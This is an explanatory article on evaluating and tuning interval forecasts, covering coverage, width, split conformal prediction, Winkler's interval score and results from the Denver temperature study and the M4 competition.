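# Scoring and tuning interval forecasts: coverage, width and the mean interval score

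## What coverage and width measure

An interval forecast consists of a lower bound, an upper bound and a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. Forecasters of energy demand, prices and epidemics publish such intervals because a single number doesn't show how wrong it may be.

The grid operator ISO New England forecasts electricity demand for every hour of the next day. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) corrects those forecasts for errors that recur with the hour and the season, then adds and subtracts 548.66 megawatts (MW) to form an interval. If the corrected forecast for 6 p.m. is 15,000 MW, the interval runs from about 14,451 to 15,549 MW. The claim is that intervals made this way contain the actual demand 90% of the time.

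The symbol α stands for the share of outcomes that may fall outside the interval, here 0.1, so the target coverage is 1−α, or 90%. Empirical coverage is the share that fell inside the intervals for a given set of forecasts. Over a test year that ended in December 2025, the New England intervals contained demand in 7,987 of the 8,758 hours with a reading, or 91.2%. Width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. In this example it is about 1,097 MW in every hour. When widths vary, forecasters usually report the mean.

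Empirical coverage estimates true coverage, the probability that an interval from this method contains the outcome. Nobody observes true coverage directly. Intervals whose coverage is below the target are usually called overconfident, and those whose coverage is above it are called underconfident or conservative (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*).

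Either measure is trivial to satisfy alone. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, similarly note that a model that always outputs the whole range of possible values meets any coverage requirement but is uninformative. A single point has zero width, but a continuous quantity such as demand will almost never equal it.

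Infinite intervals occur in practice. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares several methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. One of them, DtACI, adjusts its intervals as new errors arrive. It covered 93.9% of outcomes with a median width of 0.53 on the scale of the data, but its mean width was infinite, so at least one interval must have been infinite.

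Coverage alone is not enough to judge a forecast, even when it matches the target exactly. A forecaster could roll a ten-sided die every day and forecast "between zero and a million megawatts" on nine of the ten results and the single value 15,000 on the tenth. Coverage would be 90%, but the forecasts would be worthless, as their mean width of 900,000 MW shows. Width alone is not enough either, because it depends only on the forecast and would be the same whatever demand turned out to be. This is why Bosse and colleagues consider narrowness useful only if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities agree with what happens. *conformalForecast* (2026) applies both requirements to electricity prices: a 90% interval supports hedging only if its coverage is close to 90% and it is narrow enough to distinguish risky days from quiet ones.

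Coverage and width have to be considered together. One common way to do this is Winkler's interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width. The other is to find the shortest interval that satisfies a coverage constraint.

### Different intervals with the same coverage

A quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome stays below with probability τ, so demand has a 5% chance of falling below its 5% quantile. Any two quantiles whose levels are 90 percentage points apart form an interval with 90% coverage, such as 5% and 95%, 2% and 92%, or 9% and 99%. A continuous distribution has infinitely many such intervals, so even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution has to choose one.

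Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, define the two usual ways to choose a forecast interval. The equal-tailed interval runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile, leaving the same probability on each side. The shortest interval has the least width of all intervals that contain the outcome with probability at least 1−α. The choice matters for skewed distributions, but Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) note in *Testing interval forecasts* that it makes no difference when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak.

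Suppose, for example, that power cuts last 100 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short cuts are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. The quantile at level τ is then −100 ln(1−τ) minutes. The equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 5.1 to 299.6 minutes, a width of 294.4. The shortest 90% interval runs from zero to the 90% quantile, 230.3 minutes, so it is 22% narrower with the same coverage. Half the cuts that the equal-tailed interval misses last under about five minutes, while the shortest interval misses only long cuts, a difference that might well matter to a repair crew.

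The interval can be shorter because the density, the height of the probability curve, differs between its two ends. Moving the lower end down by a minute gains probability in proportion to the density there, and moving the upper end down by a minute loses probability in proportion to the density at that end. While the density is higher at the lower end, the forecaster can move the upper end down further than the lower end, which shortens the interval without reducing coverage. For a distribution with one peak and a tail on each side, this stops working when the two densities are equal. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) derives this condition. In the example the process stops earlier, because no power cut lasts less than zero minutes.

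A request for "a 90% interval" doesn't specify which quantiles the endpoints should be. Askanazi and colleagues start from the problem this creates for a researcher who has to rank two sets of intervals, and who may know the target coverage but not which quantiles each forecaster was aiming for.

### Average and conditional coverage

Coverage of 90% for the year can also be an average of very different seasonal figures. Suppose a band of fixed width covers 98% of hours in the eight months from October to May, when demand is easy to predict, and 74% in the four months from June to September. Average coverage, also called marginal coverage, is 90% if the months count equally. Conditional coverage is coverage within a given kind of case or at a given time. In this example, it is far below target in summer, when an operator is most likely to need the interval.

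Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee the target coverage at every value of a continuous predictor such as temperature unless it gives infinitely wide intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the results that establish this. A forecaster can instead aim for guarantees within a few broad groups, for example by calibrating summer and winter separately, but this leaves less data for each.

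When forecasts are made one after another, it is natural to condition on the past. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage and assumed errors of constant variability, even where that was clearly false. The alternative is to record each forecast as a hit or a miss and require that, at every date, the probability of a hit is 1−α given what the forecaster knew then. If that knowledge is the record of earlier hits and misses, the condition is that hits are independent of each other and each has probability 1−α. Dumitrescu and colleagues separate these two requirements, with independence restricting the order in which misses may appear and the hit probability restricting how often they may occur.

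If 100 daily forecasts at 90% have ten misses, all on consecutive days during a heat wave, coverage is exactly 90%, but after the first miss or two the next one is predictable. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) sets out the test for this, which compares how often a miss follows a hit with how often a miss follows another miss. Here a miss follows 1 of 89 hits and 9 of 10 misses, when both rates should be near 10%. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the record than one common rate, is about 47. In large samples of independent hits, it would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

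That paper's setting is banking, where value-at-risk is a loss that a bank's portfolio should exceed on only a small stated share of days, in effect an interval with one open end. At six large American banks, losses exceeded the limit less often than expected, so the banks looked conservative on average. But the excesses were large, and they appeared to cluster in time and across banks. Clustering matters because several big losses in quick succession can bankrupt a bank that would have survived the same losses spread over a year.

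The test compares each day only with the day before, so it may overlook slower patterns. Christoffersen and Pelletier therefore propose looking at the gaps between misses. For a 90% interval, these gaps should average ten days, and the chance of a gap ending should not depend on how long it has lasted.

Forecasts for several steps ahead need a looser condition. Askanazi and colleagues point out that hits from forecasts h steps ahead may depend on each other over up to h−1 steps even when the forecast has no fault. This matters for New England, where the operator forecasts all the hours of a day in advance. A single surprise that nobody could have corrected for in time can cause five missed hours in one afternoon, but missing the same five hours every afternoon for a week suggests a fault in the forecast.

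Two methods can have nearly the same average coverage but quite different runs of misses. In the New South Wales comparison, the universal-portfolio method covered 93.3% of outcomes and never missed more than three times in a row. A method labelled KT covered 92.7% but once missed seven times in a row, for three and a half hours. If misses were independent, a run of seven at KT's miss rate would appear in roughly one in 50,000 series of 2,000 half-hours, the length used in the comparison, while a longest run of three would not be unusual for the universal-portfolio method.

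### The sampling error of coverage

Empirical coverage is an estimate, and small records make it a rough one. If n hits are independent and each has probability p, their number follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the empirical coverage is

√(p(1−p)/n).

For 100 forecasts at 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. For 1,000 forecasts it is just under 1 point. Within two standard errors, a method whose true coverage is exactly 90% may easily show anything from 84% to 96% on 100 forecasts, and from about 88% to 92% on 1,000. Halving the error takes four times the data. It takes 3,600 independent forecasts to reduce the error to half a point, where 89% and 90% begin to look different.

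The formula requires independence. In the heat-wave example, ten consecutive misses are close to being one event, so a forecaster who treats them as ten pieces of evidence will trust the result far too much.

### Split conformal prediction

So far nothing has explained where 548.66 MW came from. The method is split conformal prediction, which turns any model that gives single-number forecasts into one that gives intervals. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, present it in four steps:

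1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. On a separate part, the calibration data, compute the absolute error of each of the n forecasts.
3. Sort these errors and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Add this error to each new forecast for the upper bound and subtract it for the lower.

With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, the third step selects the 90th smallest error. The New England study had 8,760 errors, one for each hour of its calibration year. Since (8,760 + 1) × 0.9 = 7,884.9, which rounds up to 7,885, the half-width was the 7,885th smallest error.

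The method works because, if the new forecast's error and the 99 old ones all arise in the same way and their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old error. The "+1" in the formula counts the new case. It hardly matters in large samples. Without it, the New England rank would have been 7,884, and *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) leaves it out. It matters more in small samples. With eight calibration errors, the rank would be ninth, which doesn't exist, so the method can guarantee 90% coverage only with an infinitely wide interval.

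The argument holds even for a poor model, whose large errors lead to wide intervals that still cover at the stated rate. But the guarantee is only for average coverage, and in this simple version every interval has the same width, whether the forecast is for a mild April night or a July heat wave. A common remedy, described by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to divide each error by an estimate of how variable the outcome is in that kind of case, so that the intervals widen where errors tend to be large.

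Using separate data for fitting, choosing and testing is standard practice well beyond this method. The forecaster fits models on training data, chooses between models or settings on validation data kept out of the fitting, and measures the result on test data left unused until every choice is final. Calibration data are closely related to validation data. When data are scarce, the forecaster can use cross-validation, which splits the data into, say, five parts, fits on four and evaluates on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been used for evaluation, and the five results are averaged.

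### Exchangeability and time series

The ranking argument relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the data stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the data are exchangeable, so are the errors of a model fitted on separate data, as *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states in its first lemma. A forecaster can therefore use the error sizes from the calibration data to estimate how large the errors will be on new cases.

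Time series can violate the exchangeability assumption in more than one way. Today's error tends to resemble yesterday's, so shuffling the days would destroy a real pattern. The process may also change, as when new solar panels alter the shape of daily demand. Sabashvili (2026) concludes in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* that conformal prediction, applied naively, then loses its coverage guarantee.

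Coverage may fall only slightly when the guarantee no longer holds, and several results bound the loss. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds it by how much the distribution of the errors changes when the new case is swapped with each of the old ones. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites a bound for series whose dependence fades with time. In that bound, the loss is of the order of √(t/n), where t is roughly the time the dependence takes to fade and n is the number of calibration errors, so four times as much calibration data halves the bound. These results are more useful for dependence that fades than for a lasting change, because calibration data from before the solar panels doesn't describe demand after them, however much of it there is.

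Dependence also makes empirical coverage vary much more from year to year, and this second effect can be the larger one in practice. Zhai and colleagues measured it on the New England intervals. If the errors were exchangeable, coverage over the test year would have fallen between 89.1% and 90.9% with 95% probability, allowing for chance in both the calibration and the test year. The observed coverage was 91.2%, so the intervals would fail a conventional calibration test. They then took 7,913 overlapping pairs of adjacent 424-hour blocks from the calibration year, calibrated on the first block of each pair and checked coverage on the second. Scaled up to a full year, the variation across pairs gave a range of 84.4% to 93.5%, which easily includes the observed 91.2%.

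The wider range depends on a model of how slowly the dependence fades, which the authors call a working approximation. It still did better in their simulations than ignoring dependence. In one simulated series with persistent swings in volatility, the conventional test at the 5% level rejected correctly calibrated intervals about 32% of the time, and more data did not help. By the simple formula, about 330 independent hours of calibration and 330 of testing would give a range as wide as New England's, though each period contains 8,760 hours. Coverage of 85% over the whole year would also have passed.

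## Winkler's interval score and how it weighs width against misses

Empirical coverage counts a miss of one megawatt the same as a miss of a thousand. In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a way to tell them apart. He treated choosing an interval as a decision with two penalties, one for its width and one for missing the outcome. According to *Trading Bias for Precision* (Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, 2008), he regarded the two bounds as an underestimate and an overestimate of the unknown quantity and looked for the interval with the lowest expected penalty.

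Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the resulting interval score back to Winkler and to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. The usual formula today is the one in the version of their paper that appeared in 2007, which *interval_sf*, a function for the statistical language R, computes. For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

- u − l, if y is inside the interval
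- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y), if y is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u), if y is above it.

Lower is better. The 2004 version multiplied everything by 2α and reversed the sign, which changes the numbers but not the ranking.

For a 90% interval, 2/α is 20. Suppose the New England forecast for 6 p.m. runs from 14,450 to 15,550 MW, a width of 1,100. If demand is 15,200 MW, the forecast is a hit and its score is 1,100. If demand is 15,560 MW, the interval misses by 10 MW and the score is 1,100 + 20 × 10 = 1,300. If demand is 16,050 MW, the miss is 500 MW and the score is 1,100 + 20 × 500 = 11,100.

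The score is in megawatts, like the forecast. A near miss scores only slightly higher than a hit, but a miss of 55 MW, a twentieth of the interval's width, doubles the score. The mean interval score over these three hours is 4,500, and the far miss accounts for 82% of the total. The mean score of a real forecast can also depend largely on a few bad hours.

### Where the expected score is lowest

A forecaster who doesn't know the outcome can still choose the interval with the lowest expected score. Let F(y) be the probability that the outcome is at most y, and suppose the distribution is continuous. If the upper bound moves up, the expected score changes at the rate

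1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)).

Raising the upper bound u changes the expected score at the rate 1 − (2/α)(1 − F(u)). The 1 is the added width, and the other term is the expected reduction in the penalty: the outcome lies above the interval with probability 1 − F(u), and each unit by which the bound rises then reduces the penalty by 2/α. Raising the bound lowers the expected score as long as the probability above it is more than α/2, so the bound should move up until that probability is exactly α/2. Moving the lower bound l down changes the expected score at the rate 1 − (2/α)F(l), so by the same argument it should move down until the probability below it is α/2. The rate never decreases as a bound moves outward, so the expected score is at its minimum where the rate reaches zero.

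The best interval is the equal-tailed one. At 90%, raising the upper end by one megawatt adds 1 to the score in every hour and subtracts 20 in the hours when demand is above the new upper end. This lowers the mean score if those hours make up more than one in twenty.

Rice and colleagues write the same trade-off as α times the half-width plus the distance of the miss, which is the interval score multiplied by α/2. The half-width therefore has weight α relative to the miss. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so cutting the half-width by 10 MW lowers the score as much as cutting the miss by 1 MW.

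The calculation also works in reverse, from penalties to coverage. If a unit of miss is penalized k times as heavily as a unit of width, the best interval covers 1 − 2/k of outcomes, so k = 8 gives 75% and k = 20 gives 90%. In *Choosing a Coverage Probability for Prediction Intervals*, Landon and Singpurwalla (2007) use Winkler's idea of adding the two penalties to choose the coverage, though they say Winkler himself was not trying to choose it. Their example is a university budgeting for the first-year students who will return for a second year. The forecast is normal, with a mean of 2,140 and a standard deviation of about 20. They set the penalty for width at its square root and let the penalty for a miss grow with the square of the distance, four times as steeply below the interval as above it. The total is lowest at a width of 62 students, which gives 88% coverage. They chose these penalties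 only for illustration. Such penalties are hard to determine in practice, which may be why most people pick a round coverage such as 90% and use the score's formula to set the penalty.

### A flat fee for each miss

A simpler rule would add the same penalty for every miss, however large. Rice and colleagues note that the forecaster should then include exactly the values whose probability density exceeds one divided by the penalty. When the outcome is very uncertain, no value may have a density that high, and the best interval under this rule is then a single point. Rice and colleagues link this to the fact that width can grow without limit but the penalty can't. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, found paradoxes of this type for losses that simply combine size and coverage.

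Gneiting and Raftery illustrate this with a simulation. They generated a series in which, if the current value is X, the next value is normal with a mean of X/2 and a standard deviation of |1 + X/2|, so some steps are much harder to forecast than others. They compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 forecasts each. The scores below are theirs, converted to the 2007 form.

| Interval | Coverage | Mean width | Mean interval score |
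|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 4.8 |
| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 7.9 |
| Least mean width for 95% average coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 5.2 |

The last interval is best if judged only by coverage and mean width. Its mean width is low because it covers a smaller share of outcomes when the standard deviation is large. It extends 2.0 standard deviations to each side when the standard deviation is 1, but only 1.34 when it is 3, where its coverage is about 82%. Once the standard deviation exceeds 7.36, the interval collapses to a point. Gneiting and Raftery call it misguided for this reason. Minimising width plus a fixed penalty of about 18.4 per miss gives the same formula. Its interval score is worse because its misses are in the steps where outcomes land furthest away.

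Giving every miss the same penalty, regardless of its size, is sometimes reasonable. Rice and colleagues consider this implausible in science, where getting closer to the truth helps even if the interval misses, but they treat decisions such as drug licensing differently because the exact value stops mattering once the decision is final.

### How flat the score is near the target

Suppose the outcome is standard normal, the target coverage is 90%, and the forecaster centres the interval correctly but gets its width wrong. An interval from −z to z then has an expected score of 2z + 40[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. The first term is the width, and the rest is the expected penalty for misses.

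| True coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.56 | 1.89 | 4.46 | 8.0% |
| 85% | 2.88 | 1.34 | 4.22 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 | 0 |
| 95% | 3.92 | 0.38 | 4.30 | 4.2% |
| 99% | 5.15 | 0.06 | 5.21 | 26.4% |

The expected score is lowest at 90% coverage, as it should be, but it stays within 1% of that minimum for any coverage between about 87% and 93%. Near the minimum, narrowing the interval reduces the width by almost exactly as much as it increases the penalty for misses, so a moderate error in coverage raises the score only slightly. Coverage that is five points too high raises the score more than coverage that is five points too low, because the last few points of coverage require much wider intervals.

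A good mean score doesn't guarantee correct coverage. The expected score is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome given what the forecaster knows. Suppose two forecasters issue 90% intervals, and their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. The first forecaster's intervals cover only 80% of outcomes and have an expected score of 4.46. The second's cover exactly 90% but have an expected score of 4.54. The first forecaster is overconfident but gets the lower, better score because its better information more than makes up for the wrong coverage. That may well be the right result if the two are competing to advise an operator, but anyone who relies on the stated 90% will get twice as many misses as promised.

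Chance makes the score an even weaker check on coverage. If two forecasters' intervals for a standard normal outcome cover 90% and 85%, and both are scored on the same 1,000 independent outcomes, the expected gap in mean score is 0.097, or about 2.4 times its standard error of 0.041. Counting hits is more sensitive, since 85% is over four standard errors below 90% with that many forecasts. If the forecasters predicted different outcomes, the standard error of the gap in scores would be about 0.18, too large to detect the gap reliably.

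It makes sense to report coverage and width as well as the score. Statnett (2026), which operates Norway's power grid, reports all three when comparing methods of forecasting the flow of balancing power.

### Consistency and elicitability

Statisticians call a score consistent for a quantity, such as the mean or the equal-tailed interval, if reporting the quantity's true value gives the lowest possible expected score for every distribution in some stated class. The score is strictly consistent if no wrong report does equally well. A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score. The mean, for example, is elicitable because expected squared error is lowest only at the mean, provided the variance is finite.

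The equal-tailed interval is also elicitable, since the derivation above shows that the interval score is strictly consistent for it for all distributions with a finite mean.

Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score is strictly consistent for the looser request of "any interval with 90% coverage". Suppose interval A covers exactly 90% under two different distributions, while interval B covers 95% under one and 85% under the other. A strictly consistent score would have to give A a better expected score than B under both distributions, and therefore also under an equal mixture of the two. But B also covers 90% under the mixture, so the two should tie, which is a contradiction. The shortest interval isn't elicitable either, unless the class of distributions is quite restricted.

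The interval score is one of many strictly consistent scores for equal-tailed intervals. Brehmer and Gneiting describe a large family that, under mild conditions, includes essentially all of them. Each member scores the two bounds separately as quantile forecasts and adds the results. For a 90% interval, the part for the upper bound is 0.05 times the distance to the outcome if the outcome is below the bound and 0.95 times the distance if it is above. The part for the lower bound swaps these two weights. Adding the two parts and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score. Other members weight the two parts differently or measure the distances on a transformed scale.

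Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the interval score is the only member of this family that is both translation invariant and symmetric, apart from versions that multiply it by a positive constant or add a term that depends only on the outcome. Translation invariance means that the score stays the same if the forecast and the outcome both shift by the same amount. A gap of 10 units therefore has to count the same anywhere on the scale, and the only increasing transformation with this property is a straight line. Symmetry means that the score stays the same if all the signs are reversed, so misses above and below count alike and the two weights must be equal. The same result follows if translation invariance is replaced by a smoothness condition and the requirement that a change of units, say from megawatts to kilowatts, rescales the score by the same factor.

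Whether to accept these requirements depends on the application. Translation invariance is natural for temperature, where the zero point is a convention, but less natural for quantities that are always positive and range over several orders of magnitude. For these, the forum post *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* recommends measuring both the width and the miss on a logarithmic scale. An interval from 10 to 20 then counts as just as wide as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The best report is still the same equal-tailed interval, because taking logarithms doesn't change which outcomes lie below a quantile.

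Treating both bounds equally may be wrong for a grid operator who fears shortages more than surpluses. The operator could triple the upper bound's part of the score. That would leave the best interval unchanged but give errors in the upper bound more weight when comparing imperfect forecasters. Tripling only the penalty for misses above the interval would instead raise the best upper bound until just 1.7% of outcomes exceed it, so the score would no longer elicit the equal-tailed interval.

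### When outcomes are whole numbers

With discrete outcomes, even the expected score does not always determine the coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting give an example with a target coverage of 80%, so α is 0.2 and the penalty is 10 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. The outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
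|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Extending the interval by one unit at either end adds 1 to the width but removes a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10, so the expected score doesn't change. The scores tie because the probability beyond the bound is exactly α/2, so any value from 0 to 1 is a 10% quantile and all four intervals are equal-tailed. An organiser could ask forecasters to report the shortest of the four, but no consistent score for the equal-tailed interval would give it a better expected score than the others.

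Exact ties like this are a special case. If the probabilities are 0.08, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.08 instead, the interval from 1 to 2 is the unique best report, with an expected score of 2.6. But it covers 84% of outcomes, so a forecaster who knows the distribution perfectly will fail a test of 80% coverage once there are enough data. Brehmer and Gneiting warn about this for data such as retail sales, and point out that comparisons by a consistent score remain valid.

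### Temperature forecasters in Denver

Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, tested whether people can produce good intervals by judgement. Between August 1972 and March 1973, four forecasters at the US National Weather Service office in Denver forecast the city's high and low temperatures during their normal shifts. They had 26 years of experience on average.

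Two of the forecasters gave equal-tailed 50% and 75% intervals. They began with the median, the temperature they thought the outcome was equally likely to fall above or below. They then divided the range below the median into two equally likely parts to get the 25% quantile, and divided the range below that in the same way to get the 12.5% quantile. They repeated these steps above the median. Finally, they checked whether the outcome seemed as likely to fall inside the 50% interval as outside it, and adjusted the bounds if not.

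The instructions illustrated this with an invented forecaster who expects a high of 92°F but knows that a cold front may arrive early. The forecaster's 50% interval is 83 to 95°F, which extends much further down than up. Among real forecasts, only 51% of the 50% intervals and about a third of the 75% intervals extended equally far on both sides of the median.

Over 132 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% intervals 73.5% of the time. With so few forecasts, both figures are within about one standard error of their targets. The mean widths were 6.23°F and 11.67°F. Intervals based on the previous five years' temperatures for the same month were more than twice as wide, at 14.83°F and 24.15°F, and their coverage was further from the targets.

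Murphy and Winkler reported coverage and width separately, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of the interval score. The mean squared error of the medians across all four forecasters was 24.0, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.9°F. If the errors were normal and the widths constant, the mean score would be about 12.5 for the 50% intervals, where a miss adds 4 per degree, and about 16.2 for the 75% intervals, where it adds 8. The intervals from past temperatures score at least their own widths, so the forecasters probably did better at both levels.

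They did less well at allowing for the forecast horizon. The 24-hour intervals were only about 4% wider than the 12-hour ones, and they contained 39.4% and 66.7% of outcomes, compared with 51.5% and 80.3% at 12 hours (calculated from the totals). Murphy and Winkler concluded that the 24-hour intervals were too narrow. This is plausible, but there were only 66 forecasts at each horizon, and both shortfalls are less than two standard errors.

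The other two forecasters had the reverse task. They centred intervals of 5°F and 9°F on their medians and stated the probability that each would contain the temperature. They were clearly overconfident. Their stated probabilities averaged 60% and 80%, but the intervals contained the temperature only 46% and 66% of the time. Over 122 forecasts, these gaps are more than three standard errors. It's less clear that the format caused the overconfidence, because each format had only two forecasters. One of the two with fixed widths also underestimated temperatures by 1.5°F on average, which would have lowered coverage in either format.

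## Mean interval scores in the M4 competition and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

An interval score has the same units as the outcome, so averaging over different series can be meaningless. Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?*, a blog post on measures for intervals, illustrates this with pints of beer, since a score in pints can't sensibly be added to one in dollars. Even when the units agree, a series with large values can dominate the average. The M4 forecasting competition rescaled every score to address this. For the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts, statisticians defended leaving the scores unscaled.

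### The scaled score in M4

M4 ran from January to May 2018. Entrants forecast 100,000 real series, from hourly to yearly, and could add 95% intervals to their point forecasts. The set included 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly and 48,000 monthly series, together 95% of the total (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019, *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*).

The competition judged intervals by the mean scaled interval score (MSIS). For each series, this is

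(mean interval score over the forecast period) / (mean of |Yₜ − Yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data),

where Yₜ is the value at time t, and m is 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly and 1 for yearly. The divisor is the average error that a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, makes on the training data. Suppose a shop's monthly sales usually differ by 50 units from those of the same month a year before. At 95%, each unit of a miss adds 40 to the score, so an interval 200 units wide that misses by 5 units scores 400, or 8 after scaling.

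The divisor depends only on past data, so it changes how much a series counts in the average but not which interval is best for that series. Castle and colleagues, who competed in M4, learned the value of m only after the competition ended, but knowing it earlier would not have changed the best interval for any series.

If a series never changed in the training data, the divisor is zero and the scaled score is infinite. Castle and colleagues set the corresponding measure for point forecasts to zero in such cases, which makes any forecast look perfect. When a series grows steadily, the divisor also depends on the length of the record. Suppose two yearly series have grown by 5% a year and now stand at 100, but the first has 20 years of history and the second has 60. The mean past change is 3.2 in the first series and 1.6 in the second, because the longer record includes many early years with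 small changes. The same interval and outcome therefore give a scaled score twice as high in the second series.

According to the organisers' web page, MOFC's *M4 competition*, M4 ranked intervals by MSIS but also published the absolute coverage difference (ACD), the distance between empirical coverage and the target of 0.95. Coverages of 93% and 97% both give an ACD of 0.02, so the ACD alone usually doesn't show whether intervals were too narrow or too wide. The coverage deviation in Bosse and colleagues' R package keeps the sign of the difference.

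Very poor intervals can also have a small ACD. Modern Forecasting simulated 1,000 monthly series with a seasonal pattern and fitted three models to each. The model without a seasonal component covered 95.8% of outcomes, closer to the target than the correctly specified model's 93.8%. But its intervals were typically 2.25 times as wide and its interval score was 2.09 times as high, probably because it treated the seasonal swings as noise.

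### How the M4 entries did

*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the results of the top five methods on the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, along with scores for several standard methods on the same data.

*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the method that came first. It smooths each series separately but trains neural networks across many series, and the networks for intervals output both bounds at once. Montero-Manso and colleagues came second by averaging the 95% bounds of three simple methods. Doornik, Castle and Hendry came third with the method described in *Card forecasts for M4* (2020). The organisers' exponential smoothing benchmark, ETS, came fourth, ahead of an entry by Fiorucci and Louzada.

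The last three rows of the table show standard methods. ARIMA predicts each value from earlier values and errors, Theta extrapolates a reduced trend, and the naive method repeats the last value.

| Method | Yearly MSIS | Quarterly MSIS | Monthly MSIS | MSIS, all three | ACD, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 23.90 | 8.55 | 7.21 | 11.59 | 0.004 |
| 2nd place | 27.48 | 9.38 | 8.66 | 13.40 | 0.016 |
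| 3rd place | 30.20 | 9.85 | 9.49 | 14.60 | 0.044 |
| 4th place (ETS) | 34.90 | 9.45 | 8.30 | 15.03 | 0.040 |
| 5th place | 35.84 | 9.42 | 8.03 | 15.12 | 0.068 |
| ARIMA | 46.23 | 11.30 | 8.72 | 18.45 | – |
| Theta | 44.45 | 11.62 | 9.55 | 18.52 | – |
| Naive | 56.55 | 14.07 | 12.30 | 23.46 | – |

The winner had the best score at every frequency, and its coverage was always within half a percentage point of 95%. Among the other entries, better scores corresponded less closely to coverage near 95%. The fifth-placed entry scored better than ETS on monthly series, although its absolute coverage difference (ACD) was larger, at 0.028 against 0.016.

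Coverage can't exceed 100%, so an ACD above 0.05 must mean that the intervals covered too little. At least four of the fifteen results for the top five methods at the three frequencies had an ACD this high. The fifth-placed entry covered 78.6% of yearly outcomes and 89.4% of quarterly ones. ETS covered 83.9% of yearly outcomes, and the third-placed entry covered 89.6% of monthly ones. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* had already found the same problem in the 1,001 series of the first M-competition. Intervals had about the right coverage on the data used for fitting, but for the great majority of series, horizons and methods, far too many future values fell outside them.

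The interval score also separates methods whose point forecasts are about equally accurate. ETS, ARIMA and Theta had almost the same scaled absolute error (1.61, 1.60 and 1.62), but the interval scores of ARIMA and Theta were 23% higher than that of ETS at the 95% level. Wang and colleagues report scores only 5 to 6% higher at the 80% level, where each unit by which an observation falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score instead of 40. The gap is probably larger at 95% because the outer bounds of ARIMA and Theta were too close to the centre, mostly in yearly data.

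Scaling didn't make the series count equally. Yearly series make up 24% of the series in the three groups but account for half of the winner's total score and 58% of the naive method's. The divisor is the typical change over one year in all three groups, but the yearly forecasts extend six years ahead, the quarterly ones two years and the monthly ones 18 months. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, so the yearly scores are much larger.

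This affected the ranking. If the yearly series are left out, the winner still comes first, with a mean of 7.65. The fifth-placed entry moves up to second (8.49), ETS is third (8.68), and the entries that came second and third drop to fourth (8.90) and fifth (9.61). For choosing a method to forecast monthly sales, the monthly scores are more useful than the overall mean.

Doornik and colleagues, who placed third, submitted 90% intervals, even though M4 specified 95%, because these had scored slightly better on held-back yearly data. After submitting, they found that this was not true at other frequencies. For each frequency, they had also chosen a single multiplier for all the widths by minimising MSIS on held-back data.

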